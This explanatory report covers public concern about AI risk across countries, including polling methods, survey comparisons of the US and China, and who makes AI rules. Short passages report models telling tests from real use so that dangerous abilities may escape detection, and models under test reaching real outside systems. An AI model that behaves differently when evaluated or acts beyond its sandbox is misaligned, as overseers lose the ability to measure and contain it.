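# Public concern about AI risk in different countries, and whether citizens can influence AI policy abroad

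## What people mean by AI risk, and who decides how AI is governed

AI risk is any harm that people expect from artificial intelligence, whether a phone scam with a cloned voice, a lost job or a disaster that kills millions. AI governance is the body of laws, regulations, international agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. Concern about AI risk varies a good deal from country to country. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, found that people in China and India were often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Great Britain. The strongest AI systems come almost entirely from American and Chinese companies, but their effects cross borders. People in Britain or Kenya may therefore have good reason to care what American and Chinese officials decide, though they have no vote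 in either country.

Discussions of this subject often conflate three questions: how worried people are, which companies and governments they address, and which of those they can influence. These need separate answers because a worried public may never write to anyone, while a few persistent campaigners may change a policy that most people have never heard of. Opinion surveys are almost entirely about worry. In a database of 189 public opinion studies that Dreksler and colleagues analysed, 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe about AI and only 7% were about what they do. A protest outside a company's office shows whom the protesters chose to address, but they may have chosen that company more because they could get to its office than because it frightened them most.

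### Everyday harms, lost jobs and catastrophe

Everyday harms are the ones people already run into, such as fraud, fake videos and bad advice from a chatbot. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference produced with Chinese and foreign experts, collects recent cases. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals used AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials. Before Ireland's presidential election that year, a fake video falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which counts AI incidents and hazards in the news, recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. Growing press interest in AI accounts for some unknown part of that rise.

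The evidence on jobs is more limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for governments with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others expect employment and wages to fall substantially. In South Korea, employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, according to Bank of Korea findings cited by the World Internet Conference. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs, but the bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring.

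Catastrophic AI risk means harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. It could come from misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon, or from AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for such a loss of control. It also noted that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities might go undetected. By November the World Internet Conference could cite incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which models being tested had reached and affected real outside systems. These were small-scale security failures. Knowledge of catastrophic risk still comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement, which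 is one reason informed people disagree about it so widely.

People can welcome AI products and still fear where the technology is going. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, all of which sell AI, presents AI as a major force for science, industry and public services. It also says that "Humanity currently lacks rigorous scientific guarantees that ASI will remain controllable", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that match or substantially exceed the best human performance across important fields. The report urges caution in developing such systems until there is adequate assurance of safety. These positions are consistent because the products on sale today are different from the systems that developers may build in some years' time. Someone who likes their translation app can also hold both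 views, but if a pollster asks only whether AI does more good than harm, their answer may not reveal their fear of future systems.

### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. More companies compete in China. Foreigners are most likely to know DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others also maintain their own models, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a strong one. The two countries' aims also differ. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen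 manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

American companies mostly keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through a service the company controls. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run. People hoping to influence a developer can press it to change or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copies.

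How far the Chinese models trail depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which tests models for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier after an evaluation in April 2026. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat leading American models at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), which prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). American models still led on other tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest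 American models reached step 28.5.

By October, the state newspaper China Daily was reporting a performance gap of around 3 percent between American and Chinese models, the smallest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). A month later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. Both could be right, since a small difference in score can take many months to close. In late 2026, American models seemed to be some months ahead on broad measures, with Chinese models level or ahead on particular tasks.

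### Who makes the rules

In the United States, Congress passes federal laws and the states pass their own. The president and the federal departments act through orders and regulations, and the White House budget office instructs agencies on their own use of AI. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models and develops standards but does not make law.

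In the United Kingdom, Parliament makes the law, mostly by passing bills that ministers introduce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI policy and houses the AI Security Institute (AISI), which worked with the American centre on the Kimi K3 test. Like the American centre, AISI tests models but has no power to ban them. Its first report on trends, published in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems.

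Of the four, the European Union has the most comprehensive AI law, the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, adopted it in 2024. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission oversees compliance.

China has no single AI law of that kind. Deputies to the national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), do not win their seats in competitive elections. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafts and enforces most of the specific rules on AI services, often with other ministries. The World Internet Conference lists CAC measures on generative AI services (2023), on labels for AI-generated content (2025), and on human-like chatbots and AI agents (both 2026). TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, writes technical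 guidance, including the third version of an AI safety framework, published in September 2026.

Companies write rules as well. Twelve of them published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These documents set out how a developer plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such commitments remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of these practices by law. A citizen with a complaint about frontier AI could therefore reasonably take it to a legislature, a ministry or the company itself.

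### How to read a poll

How reliable a poll is depends first on who answered it. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so the pollster can estimate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure. An online panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys. Pollsters can set quotas or weight the answers so that the panel matches the population in age, sex or education, but people who join panels may still differ from people who don't. In China, online panels overrepresent urban and educated people. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the 112 studies with the relevant information used probability samples. Another 39% made some effort to correct their samples, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

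The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. At the usual 95% confidence level it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. For a share of 50% and 1,000 respondents it comes to about 3 percentage points either way. If pollsters repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges they calculated would contain the true figure. The margin grows for smaller groups, to about 6 points for 250 respondents, and for comparisons: the difference between two countries with 1,000 respondents each has a margin of about 4.4 points. None of this corrects for a skewed sample. A panel that leaves out villagers will still leave them out at 100,000 respondents, and the tiny margin of error will then be misleading.

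Wording can matter as much as sampling. An earlier question about crime may affect the answer to a later one about safety, and one respondent may take "AI" to mean a chatbot while another thinks of a surveillance camera. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that people were more supportive of AI that assists human skill, as in medical diagnosis, than of AI that replaces judgement or threatens civil liberties. AGI was almost absent from the empirical studies. Most polls on "AI" therefore reveal little about public views of catastrophic AI risk unless they ask about it specifically.

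Respondents also answer questions on which they have no opinion. The polling firm Ipsos regularly includes an invented politician in its surveys, and in 2022 about 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about this person. An "I don't know" option lets people avoid giving an opinion they don't hold, but Dreksler and colleagues found one in only 11% of the questions in their database.

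Two surveys of the same public can produce quite different headlines if one offers a middle answer and the other forces a choice. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked adults to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, the largest group, 43%, thought they were about equal, while 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. Pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, but that ratio alone could suggest a more fearful country than the full results show.

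International surveys often report a median across countries. To find it, the pollster ranks the countries by, for example, the share of people who are worried, and takes the figure for the country in the middle. If the shares in five countries are 20%, 30%, 34%, 50% and 60%, the median is 34%, while the average is nearly 39%. A country of five million people counts as much as one of a billion, so the median is not the share of humanity that is worried. It also depends on which countries took part, and includes no Chinese answers if the pollster could not work in China.

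## What surveys of many countries find

In most large international surveys published in 2025 and 2026, Americans were among the people most worried about AI. There is less evidence on China, because several pollsters interviewed nobody on the mainland. Pollsters that did interview people there found Chinese respondents 27 to 55 percentage points more favourable to AI than Americans, depending on the question. Few of the questions in these surveys were about catastrophe.

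### Surveys that included mainland China

The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. In China, 69% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. In 2025, the communications firm Edelman found a wider gap in trust, with 87% of people in China trusting AI compared with 32% of Americans.

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* shows the narrowest of these gaps. It draws on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025. Respondents rated possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", from very serious to not at all serious. GlobeScan published the answers of Gen Z, roughly people born since the late 1990s. In that group, 40% of Americans and 13% of Chinese respondents called the dangers very serious, as did 19% in Hong Kong, which GlobeScan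 counted separately.

Samples of young people are small. The survey averaged about 970 people per market, so if a fifth of them were Gen Z, each national figure rests on fewer than 200 answers. The margin of error would be about 7 points for the American figure and 5 for the Chinese one, and the 27-point gap between them is well outside those margins. The order of the six most worried publics is much less certain because India, the United States, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Australia all fall between 34% and 40%.

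Ipsos's annual AI Monitor instead asks people separately whether AI products make them excited and whether they make them nervous, so a respondent can agree with both. The 2025 round surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. Ipsos supplied the Chinese results to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of AI data from Stanford University's HAI institute. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most likely to be excited, and fewer than half in either country were nervous. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% across all the countries surveyed.

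The next round, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), published in June, covered 32 countries. Excitement and nervousness were almost equal overall, and often the same people felt both. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Because Ipsos presents its main findings by region, the 2025 round remains the better guide to China.

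The Melbourne and GlobeScan surveys both took place online, which matters most in countries where many people rarely go online. Stanford HAI notes that the Melbourne respondents in Nigeria were disproportionately urban and educated. More than 80% of the employees surveyed in China, India and Nigeria used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Across whole populations, however, AI use rises with national income. The Melbourne researchers still found differences between countries after controlling for age and education.

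Such controls cannot account for people the sample missed entirely. If the Melbourne sample represented only 70% of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other 30% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the favourable share would drop from 69% to 48%, still well above the American 35%. GlobeScan's result is more sensitive to missing people. If its sample missed 30% of young Chinese people, and everyone it missed thought the dangers very serious, the Chinese figure would rise from 13% to 39%, level with the American one. Real populations are never so unanimous, so a skewed sample alone is unlikely to have produced either gap. How frankly people in China answer is a separate uncertainty.

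### A worried West, with exceptions

The surveys with the best samples did not cover China. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries, not including mainland China. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025. Interviewers worked by phone in 13 of these countries and face to face in ten, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Australians answered through a panel that Pew describes as probability-based. In the United States, 5,023 members of a panel built by random sampling of home addresses answered in June.

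Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 42% felt both equally, and 16% were mainly excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), only Italy matched the American figure of 50%, while the share was 19% in India and 16% in South Korea.

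Pew repeated the question in 2026 in a larger group of 37 countries, and Lippert (2026) reports the results in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. The fieldwork ran from February to June and reached more than 50,000 people, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). A median of 37% were mainly concerned about AI, and 41% were equally concerned and excited. The rise from 34% does not show a trend, because the countries changed between the two surveys. Israel was the only place where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Neither account of the survey gives a figure for mainland China.

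The new survey also asked people what AI would do to jobs in their country over the next 20 years. A median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% were not sure. The share expecting fewer jobs was highest in South Korea and Australia, both at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. People expecting fewer jobs outnumbered those expecting more in 34 countries. In Nigeria the two groups were nearly equal, at 26% and 27%, and in Thailand and the Philippines the most common answer was "not sure". Fear of job losses was generally higher in rich countries.

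A week later Gallup published the first results of a study with Microsoft that will eventually cover 140 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the first 37 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), a senior Gallup scientist said that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry, and that such worry "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". That seems premature, because Gallup did not yet have results for Germany or France, and two of the three exceptions are in the Middle East and North Africa. It is unclear whether mainland China was among the first 37 countries.

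Gallup also measured trust, but only trust in AI "to provide accurate information". The same scientist pointed out that people may mean other things by trust, such as safety, fairness or privacy. That is a good reason to be cautious about Edelman's figures too.

The British research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including mainland China, about their main concerns for the next five years. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, just over a third named the development of AI, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Job losses, loss of human control and misuse were common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". These scenarios are closer to catastrophic risk than anything Pew asked about, but the answers don't show how many people expect a catastrophe. The United States and Canada were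 the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most optimistic, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

Opinion on AI varies widely among Western countries. In GlobeScan's survey, 34% of young Australians and 30% of young Britons thought AI's dangers were very serious, compared with 18% of young people in France and Sweden and 16% in the Netherlands. In Gallup's survey, however, the Netherlands was among the most worried countries. Some European countries have also been warming to AI. Ipsos found that the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and five in Britain. All three remained less positive than many Asian and Latin American countries.

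### How American opinion has changed

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI, which makes its surveys one of the few long series on the subject. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 18% to 9%.

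Nearly all of the increase came in a single year, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Ipsos also saw opinion shift suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 rounds and then change little. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the timing suggests that it contributed, though a yearly poll cannot separate its effect from that of other events in those months.

The flat line since 2023 hides large changes by age.

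| Americans more concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 52 |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among American adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, so the national figure has hardly changed. The share of Americans under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 64% to 71%.

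Public First's polling suggests a sharper recent change. According to The Next Web, it found that Americans' positive feelings about AI far outweighed their negative ones two years ago but now barely do. Over the same period, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose only from 51% to 52%. Pew's probability sample makes its trend more reliable, but its question may miss people who like AI less than they did and still feel equally concerned and excited.

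### How the question changes the ranking

A country's place in these surveys depends heavily on what the pollster asked and whom.

| Survey | Question | Among the most worried | Among the least worried | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Is the spread of AI in daily life more a cause of concern or of excitement? | United States, Italy | South Korea, India | Not surveyed |
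| Pew, 2026 | Will AI mean fewer or more jobs in the country? | South Korea, Australia | Nigeria | No figure reported |
| GlobeScan, Gen Z, 2025 | How serious a global problem are AI's dangers? | India, United States | Japan, Thailand, Italy, China | Surveyed |
| Public First, 2026 | Will AI make society better or worse? | United States, Canada | Nigeria, Vietnam | Not surveyed |

India and Italy nearly swap places between two surveys. In Pew's 2025 survey, 19% of Indians and about half of Italians were mainly concerned about AI. In GlobeScan's survey a few months later, young Indians and young Americans tied for the highest share, at 40%, while young Italians were near the bottom at 13%, the same as young Chinese.

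Wording probably explains much of this. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, while GlobeScan asks them only to rate a danger, so an enthusiastic user of AI can still call its dangers very serious. If the same people had answered both surveys, at least 21 in 100 Indians would have called the dangers very serious without being mainly concerned, and at least 37 in 100 Italians would have been mainly concerned without calling the dangers very serious. An Italian may, for example, dislike finding AI in every app but regard war or climate change as a far bigger problem. The published GlobeScan figure also leaves out everyone who chose "somewhat serious", and a public that calls most of the world's problems very serious will rank high on AI as well.

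In 18 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, older adults were more concerned than younger ones. Counting only Gen Z would normally lower the figure, which fits the Italian result but makes the Indian one more surprising. Worry about jobs may partly explain the Indian result. In Pew's 2026 survey, Indians aged 18 to 34 were more afraid than older Indians that AI would take jobs, and the same age gap appeared in Canada, France, Sweden, Indonesia and several other countries.

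Pew also interviewed Indians in person, and only 14% of them had heard or read a lot about AI. GlobeScan surveyed Indians online, and its respondents had probably heard more. Indian opinion may also have been changing, since Ipsos recorded a 14-point rise in nervousness in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest of any country it surveyed. To separate these effects, a pollster would have to ask the same Indians both questions, and include young and old people, online and in person.

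South Korea's results show that a pollster can get seemingly conflicting answers to different questions even when its methods are good. The country was the least concerned in Pew's 2025 survey and, a year later, tied for first in expecting AI to reduce jobs. A Korean who uses AI every day and likes it may still expect it to replace many office workers. Stanford HAI reports, however, that when Ipsos asked in 2025 whether AI was more likely to create or eliminate jobs, more than 60% of South Koreans expected it to create them. That figure needs some caution because the chart printed with it covers a different question. The lack of a middle option may explain part of the difference between the two jobs results.

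The link between wealth and worry about jobs can even reverse. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* describes another international poll, in which concern about AI-driven job losses was highest in the Philippines, India and Indonesia and lowest in Estonia, Sweden and Norway. Among high-income economies, the unconcerned outnumbered the concerned by 20 points. Pew asked for a forecast about the whole country. Both patterns could be true if the other poll's respondents were thinking of their own livelihoods, because a Swede may expect AI to destroy many jobs and still have savings and unemployment insurance to rely on. Filipinos, who most often told Pew they were not sure, may have had much more to lose.

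The American and Chinese results vary less from survey to survey than most. Americans were among the most worried in all four surveys in the table. Chinese respondents were favourable to AI, or relatively unworried about it, in the Melbourne, Edelman, Ipsos and GlobeScan surveys. The size of the gap between the two countries is much less certain than its direction.

### How much of the difference lies between countries

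Country rankings don't show how much people within each country differ. In the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), research institutes put the same questions to people in many countries. Differences between countries account for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes to AI in its data, and the rest is between people in the same country.

A small example shows how this can be true when national averages differ a lot. Take two countries with 100 people each. In one, 62 people are worried about AI, and in the other, 38. Score each worried person 1 and each unworried person 0. The average over all 200 people is 0.5. Statisticians measure variation by squaring each person's distance from the average and taking the mean of the squares. Everyone is exactly 0.5 from the average, so the total variation is

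0.5² = 0.25.

The two national averages, 0.62 and 0.38, are each 0.12 from the overall average. The variation between the countries is therefore

0.12² = 0.0144,

which is 5.8% of the total. A gap of 24 points would make a good headline, yet it leaves more than 94% of the variation inside the two countries.

Two people picked at random, one from each country, will give the same answer 47% of the time. In 38% of pairs only the person from the more worried country will be worried, and in 14% only the person from the other country will be. Nationality is therefore a weak guide to what an individual thinks, even when one country has a larger share of worried people. A phrase such as "Americans fear AI" is shorthand for saying that this share is higher in the United States than in some other countries. In 2026, after years of high concern, 46% of American adults were still either mainly excited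 or equally excited and concerned.

China was not in the ISSP data, and the gap between China and the United States may be larger than most. If the two countries had equal populations, the difference between the Melbourne figures of 69% and 35% would account for about 12% of the total variation in answers, and the difference between Edelman's 87% and 32% would account for 31%. Both calculations make the generous assumption that the survey answers are accurate and complete. In both cases, most of the variation would be within the two countries, but the ISSP result alone does not show how much Chinese and American opinion differ.

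### Whom people trust to regulate AI

People often have views on how foreign governments handle AI, although they can't vote there. In 2025 Pew asked people whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Trust in one's own country was highest in India (89%), Indonesia (74%) and Israel (72%), and lowest in Greece (22%). Among Americans, 44% trusted their country and 47% did not.

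Stanford HAI cites a survey in which only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest share was 81%, in Singapore. Pew's figure of 44% for Americans may be higher partly because Pew asked about "the country", which can include courts and state legislatures that people trust more than the federal government.

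Among foreign regulators the EU did best in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* gives these medians for the 25 countries:

| Regulator | Trust (%) | Do not trust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53 | 34 |
| United States | 37 | 48 |
| China | 27 | 60 |

Trust in China was lowest in Japan, at 7%. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it. In the United States, 13% trusted China and 43% trusted the EU, about the same share as trusted their own country.

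Opinions sometimes differ more within countries than between them. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to do so, compared with 15% of those on the left. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their own country to regulate AI.

People's trust in a government to regulate AI seems to depend more on their general opinion of that government than on its AI rules. Few respondents can have compared the EU's AI Act with the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. The figures for China were 55% and 21%. People who were excited about AI also tended to trust regulators more. Among Greeks,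 62% of those mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, twice the share among those mainly concerned.

If general reputation drives these answers, they should change as reputations change. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Miner, 2026) reported that by July 2026 China had overtaken the United States in favourability in most of the countries Pew surveyed. Two months later, China came out ahead of both the United States and the EU on trust to regulate AI. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reported this result, which covers 12 countries and regions, far fewer than the 37 in the full survey. In the seven middle-income countries asked, the medians were 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, according to The News International. Respondents in Bangladesh, Malaysia,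 Pakistan and Sri Lanka all trusted China most. None of those four countries was in the 2025 survey, so the rise in China's median from 27% to 43% cannot measure how much trust in China has grown.

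## Surveys inside China, and how far the answers can be trusted

The international surveys that included mainland China were mostly about benefits, trust and daily life. A few other surveys of Chinese people covered whether AI could threaten humanity. Their respondents were less alarmed than Americans but still concerned, and large majorities wanted rules for AI. The exact numbers are somewhat doubtful, because people may have hidden their real views or read the answer scale differently from Americans, and those who answer surveys in China are not typical of the country.

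### Chinese views on catastrophe in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports some of the most direct recent evidence, from a nine-country survey about military AI that also included questions about AI in general. Ipsos questioned 1,000 people online in each country between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers for "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity" and two other statements.

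| | Existential threat to humanity | Losing control over our lives | Widespread job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.65 | 5.31 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 5.60 | 5.34 | 5.36 |
| United States | 5.59 | 5.27 | 5.23 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 4.74 | 4.94 |
| Spain | 5.40 | 5.19 | 5.34 |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 5.11 | 5.29 |
| Germany | 5.03 | 5.05 | 4.49 |
| China | 4.89 | 4.20 | 4.67 |
| Italy | 4.85 | 5.12 | 5.10 |

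The middle of the scale is 4, so Chinese respondents leaned towards agreeing that unchecked AI could threaten humanity. They agreed with this more than with any other statement about risk. Americans agreed more strongly, by 0.70 points. With roughly 900 answers from each country, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.15 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

China's average for existential threat is too close to Italy's and Germany's to tell them apart, so the divide is not simply between China and the West. Wording may have lowered the German average. The original German statement says that uncontrolled AI *will* be an existential threat, while the English and Chinese versions say only that it could be. Some Germans who disagreed might have accepted the weaker statement.

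China stands out more on the statement that people risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over decisions. Its average was more than half a point below that of Finland, the next lowest country. Jungherr and colleagues also averaged responses to all four of their risk statements, including a fourth that AI would help political parties manipulate voters. China had the lowest score of the nine countries, 4.56, compared with 5.30 in the United States. It also had the highest score for expected benefits, 5.24, compared with 4.55 in the United States.

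As in other surveys, people in the same country disagreed a good deal. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen American would be more worried about an existential threat than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about 62% of the time.

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, argues that trust in AI does not necessarily make people less aware of its risks. The 87% of people in China who told Edelman they trusted AI may therefore include many who would also call it dangerous.

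### The pause poll and the student survey

Two older polls, taken when AI was much weaker, asked in more detail about catastrophe and its remedies. On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Within a week the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research group, had put the proposal to 566 people in an anonymous online questionnaire. It published the results in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023).

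About 27.4% of respondents supported the pause that the letter proposed, and another 5.7% wanted to pause all research on large models for six months. Another 30.6% opposed a pause, and 29.5% thought a pause would not work. In the same week, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", and 69% supported it while 13% opposed it. The American question mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fear of "profound risks to society", which probably raised support. It also had no option for people who thought a pause would be useless. Among respondents who took a side, support was about 52% in the Chinese poll and 84% in the American one. That gap is still wide, but it is narrower than the one between 27% and 69%.

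Of the same Chinese respondents, 90.81% said that every large model used in social services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework. Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause but 81% supported mandatory rules. The question was easy to agree with because it included no drawbacks or specific rules. Still, the answers suggest that few Chinese opponents of a pause also opposed regulation. Some supporters of a pause gave reasons also heard in California, including loss of control and threats to human existence.

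The sample did not represent the Chinese public well. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence does not say how it chose respondents, and many of them worked in AI or studied it. The survey took place only four months after the release of ChatGPT, yet 92% of respondents had already heard of "giant AI models".

A year later, from 18 to 20 April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 1,028 students, about half from their own university and half from Tsinghua University. These are China's two most prestigious universities, and many of their graduates go on to influential jobs. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, published the findings in its journal *China Brief*. 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society, and 7.5% disagreed. Men were somewhat more optimistic than women (83% compared with 76%).

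The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them nearly the same question, so the result is limited evidence about China in particular. A ranking also shows only relative fear, and someone can be very afraid of AI and still put nuclear war first. When asked separately whether AI might threaten the existence of the human race, 17% of the students agreed and 64% disagreed. In a YouGov poll with similar wording, 44% of Americans had said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction.

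Only half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than people. The others had less reason to expect a catastrophe from machines that escape human control. When asked which AI risk concerned them most, 27% chose surveillance, the most common answer, and existential risk came second.

Most of the students (85%) wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, while 6% did not. A pause was less popular, with 35% for it and 43% against. About 61% disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between the United States and China, while 26% agreed. This suggests that the students did not see AI only as a race for China to win.

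Neither poll measures current opinion. In April 2023 a limit at GPT-4's level would have mainly affected a few American companies, but now it would also stop the leading Chinese developers. In April 2024 the students were judging AI mostly by chatbots. Since then AI models have begun to carry out long tasks on their own, and some have reached real outside systems during tests. Nobody has published a repeat of the student survey, so it is hard to say whether these events have changed the views of similar students. Agreement was higher in the 2026 survey, but this does not prove a trend, because the respondents were a much broader group and the statement was about *unchecked* AI.

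### A rise in worry between 2019 and 2023

The best evidence of change comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, which asked the same questions of 4,000 city residents in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. Yang and Zhang (2024) report in *Cognition and Empowerment* that agreement with the statement "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, while optimism about AI fell. These are average scores, so the rise does not mean that another 10% of people became worried.

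Most of this worry was probably about everyday harms. In 2023, AI news about fraud drew the most attention, from 49% of respondents. In May that year, police had publicised a case in which criminals used AI to cheat a company's legal representative in Fuzhou out of 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes. Respondents' agreement that AI might take their own job averaged about 45 out of 100, and was slightly higher among younger people and those without a degree.

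Doubts about whether people answered frankly matter less for a trend like this than for a comparison between countries. If caution lowered the worry score by 10 points in both 2019 and 2023, it would not affect the change Yang and Zhang measured, though that change would be distorted if people had become more or less afraid to speak in the meantime. The simplest reading is that Chinese city residents became more worried as AI entered their lives, while remaining less worried than Americans. American concern also rose over those years, so the two publics may have been moving in the same direction from different starting points.

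### How a list experiment works

Preference falsification means stating an opinion other than one's own, in a survey or in public, because the true one seems risky. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in the 1980s and used it to explain why revolutions can come as a surprise, even in countries whose citizens had seemed loyal. Promising anonymity may not solve the problem, because someone in China who opens a survey link on a phone cannot check who will see the answers.

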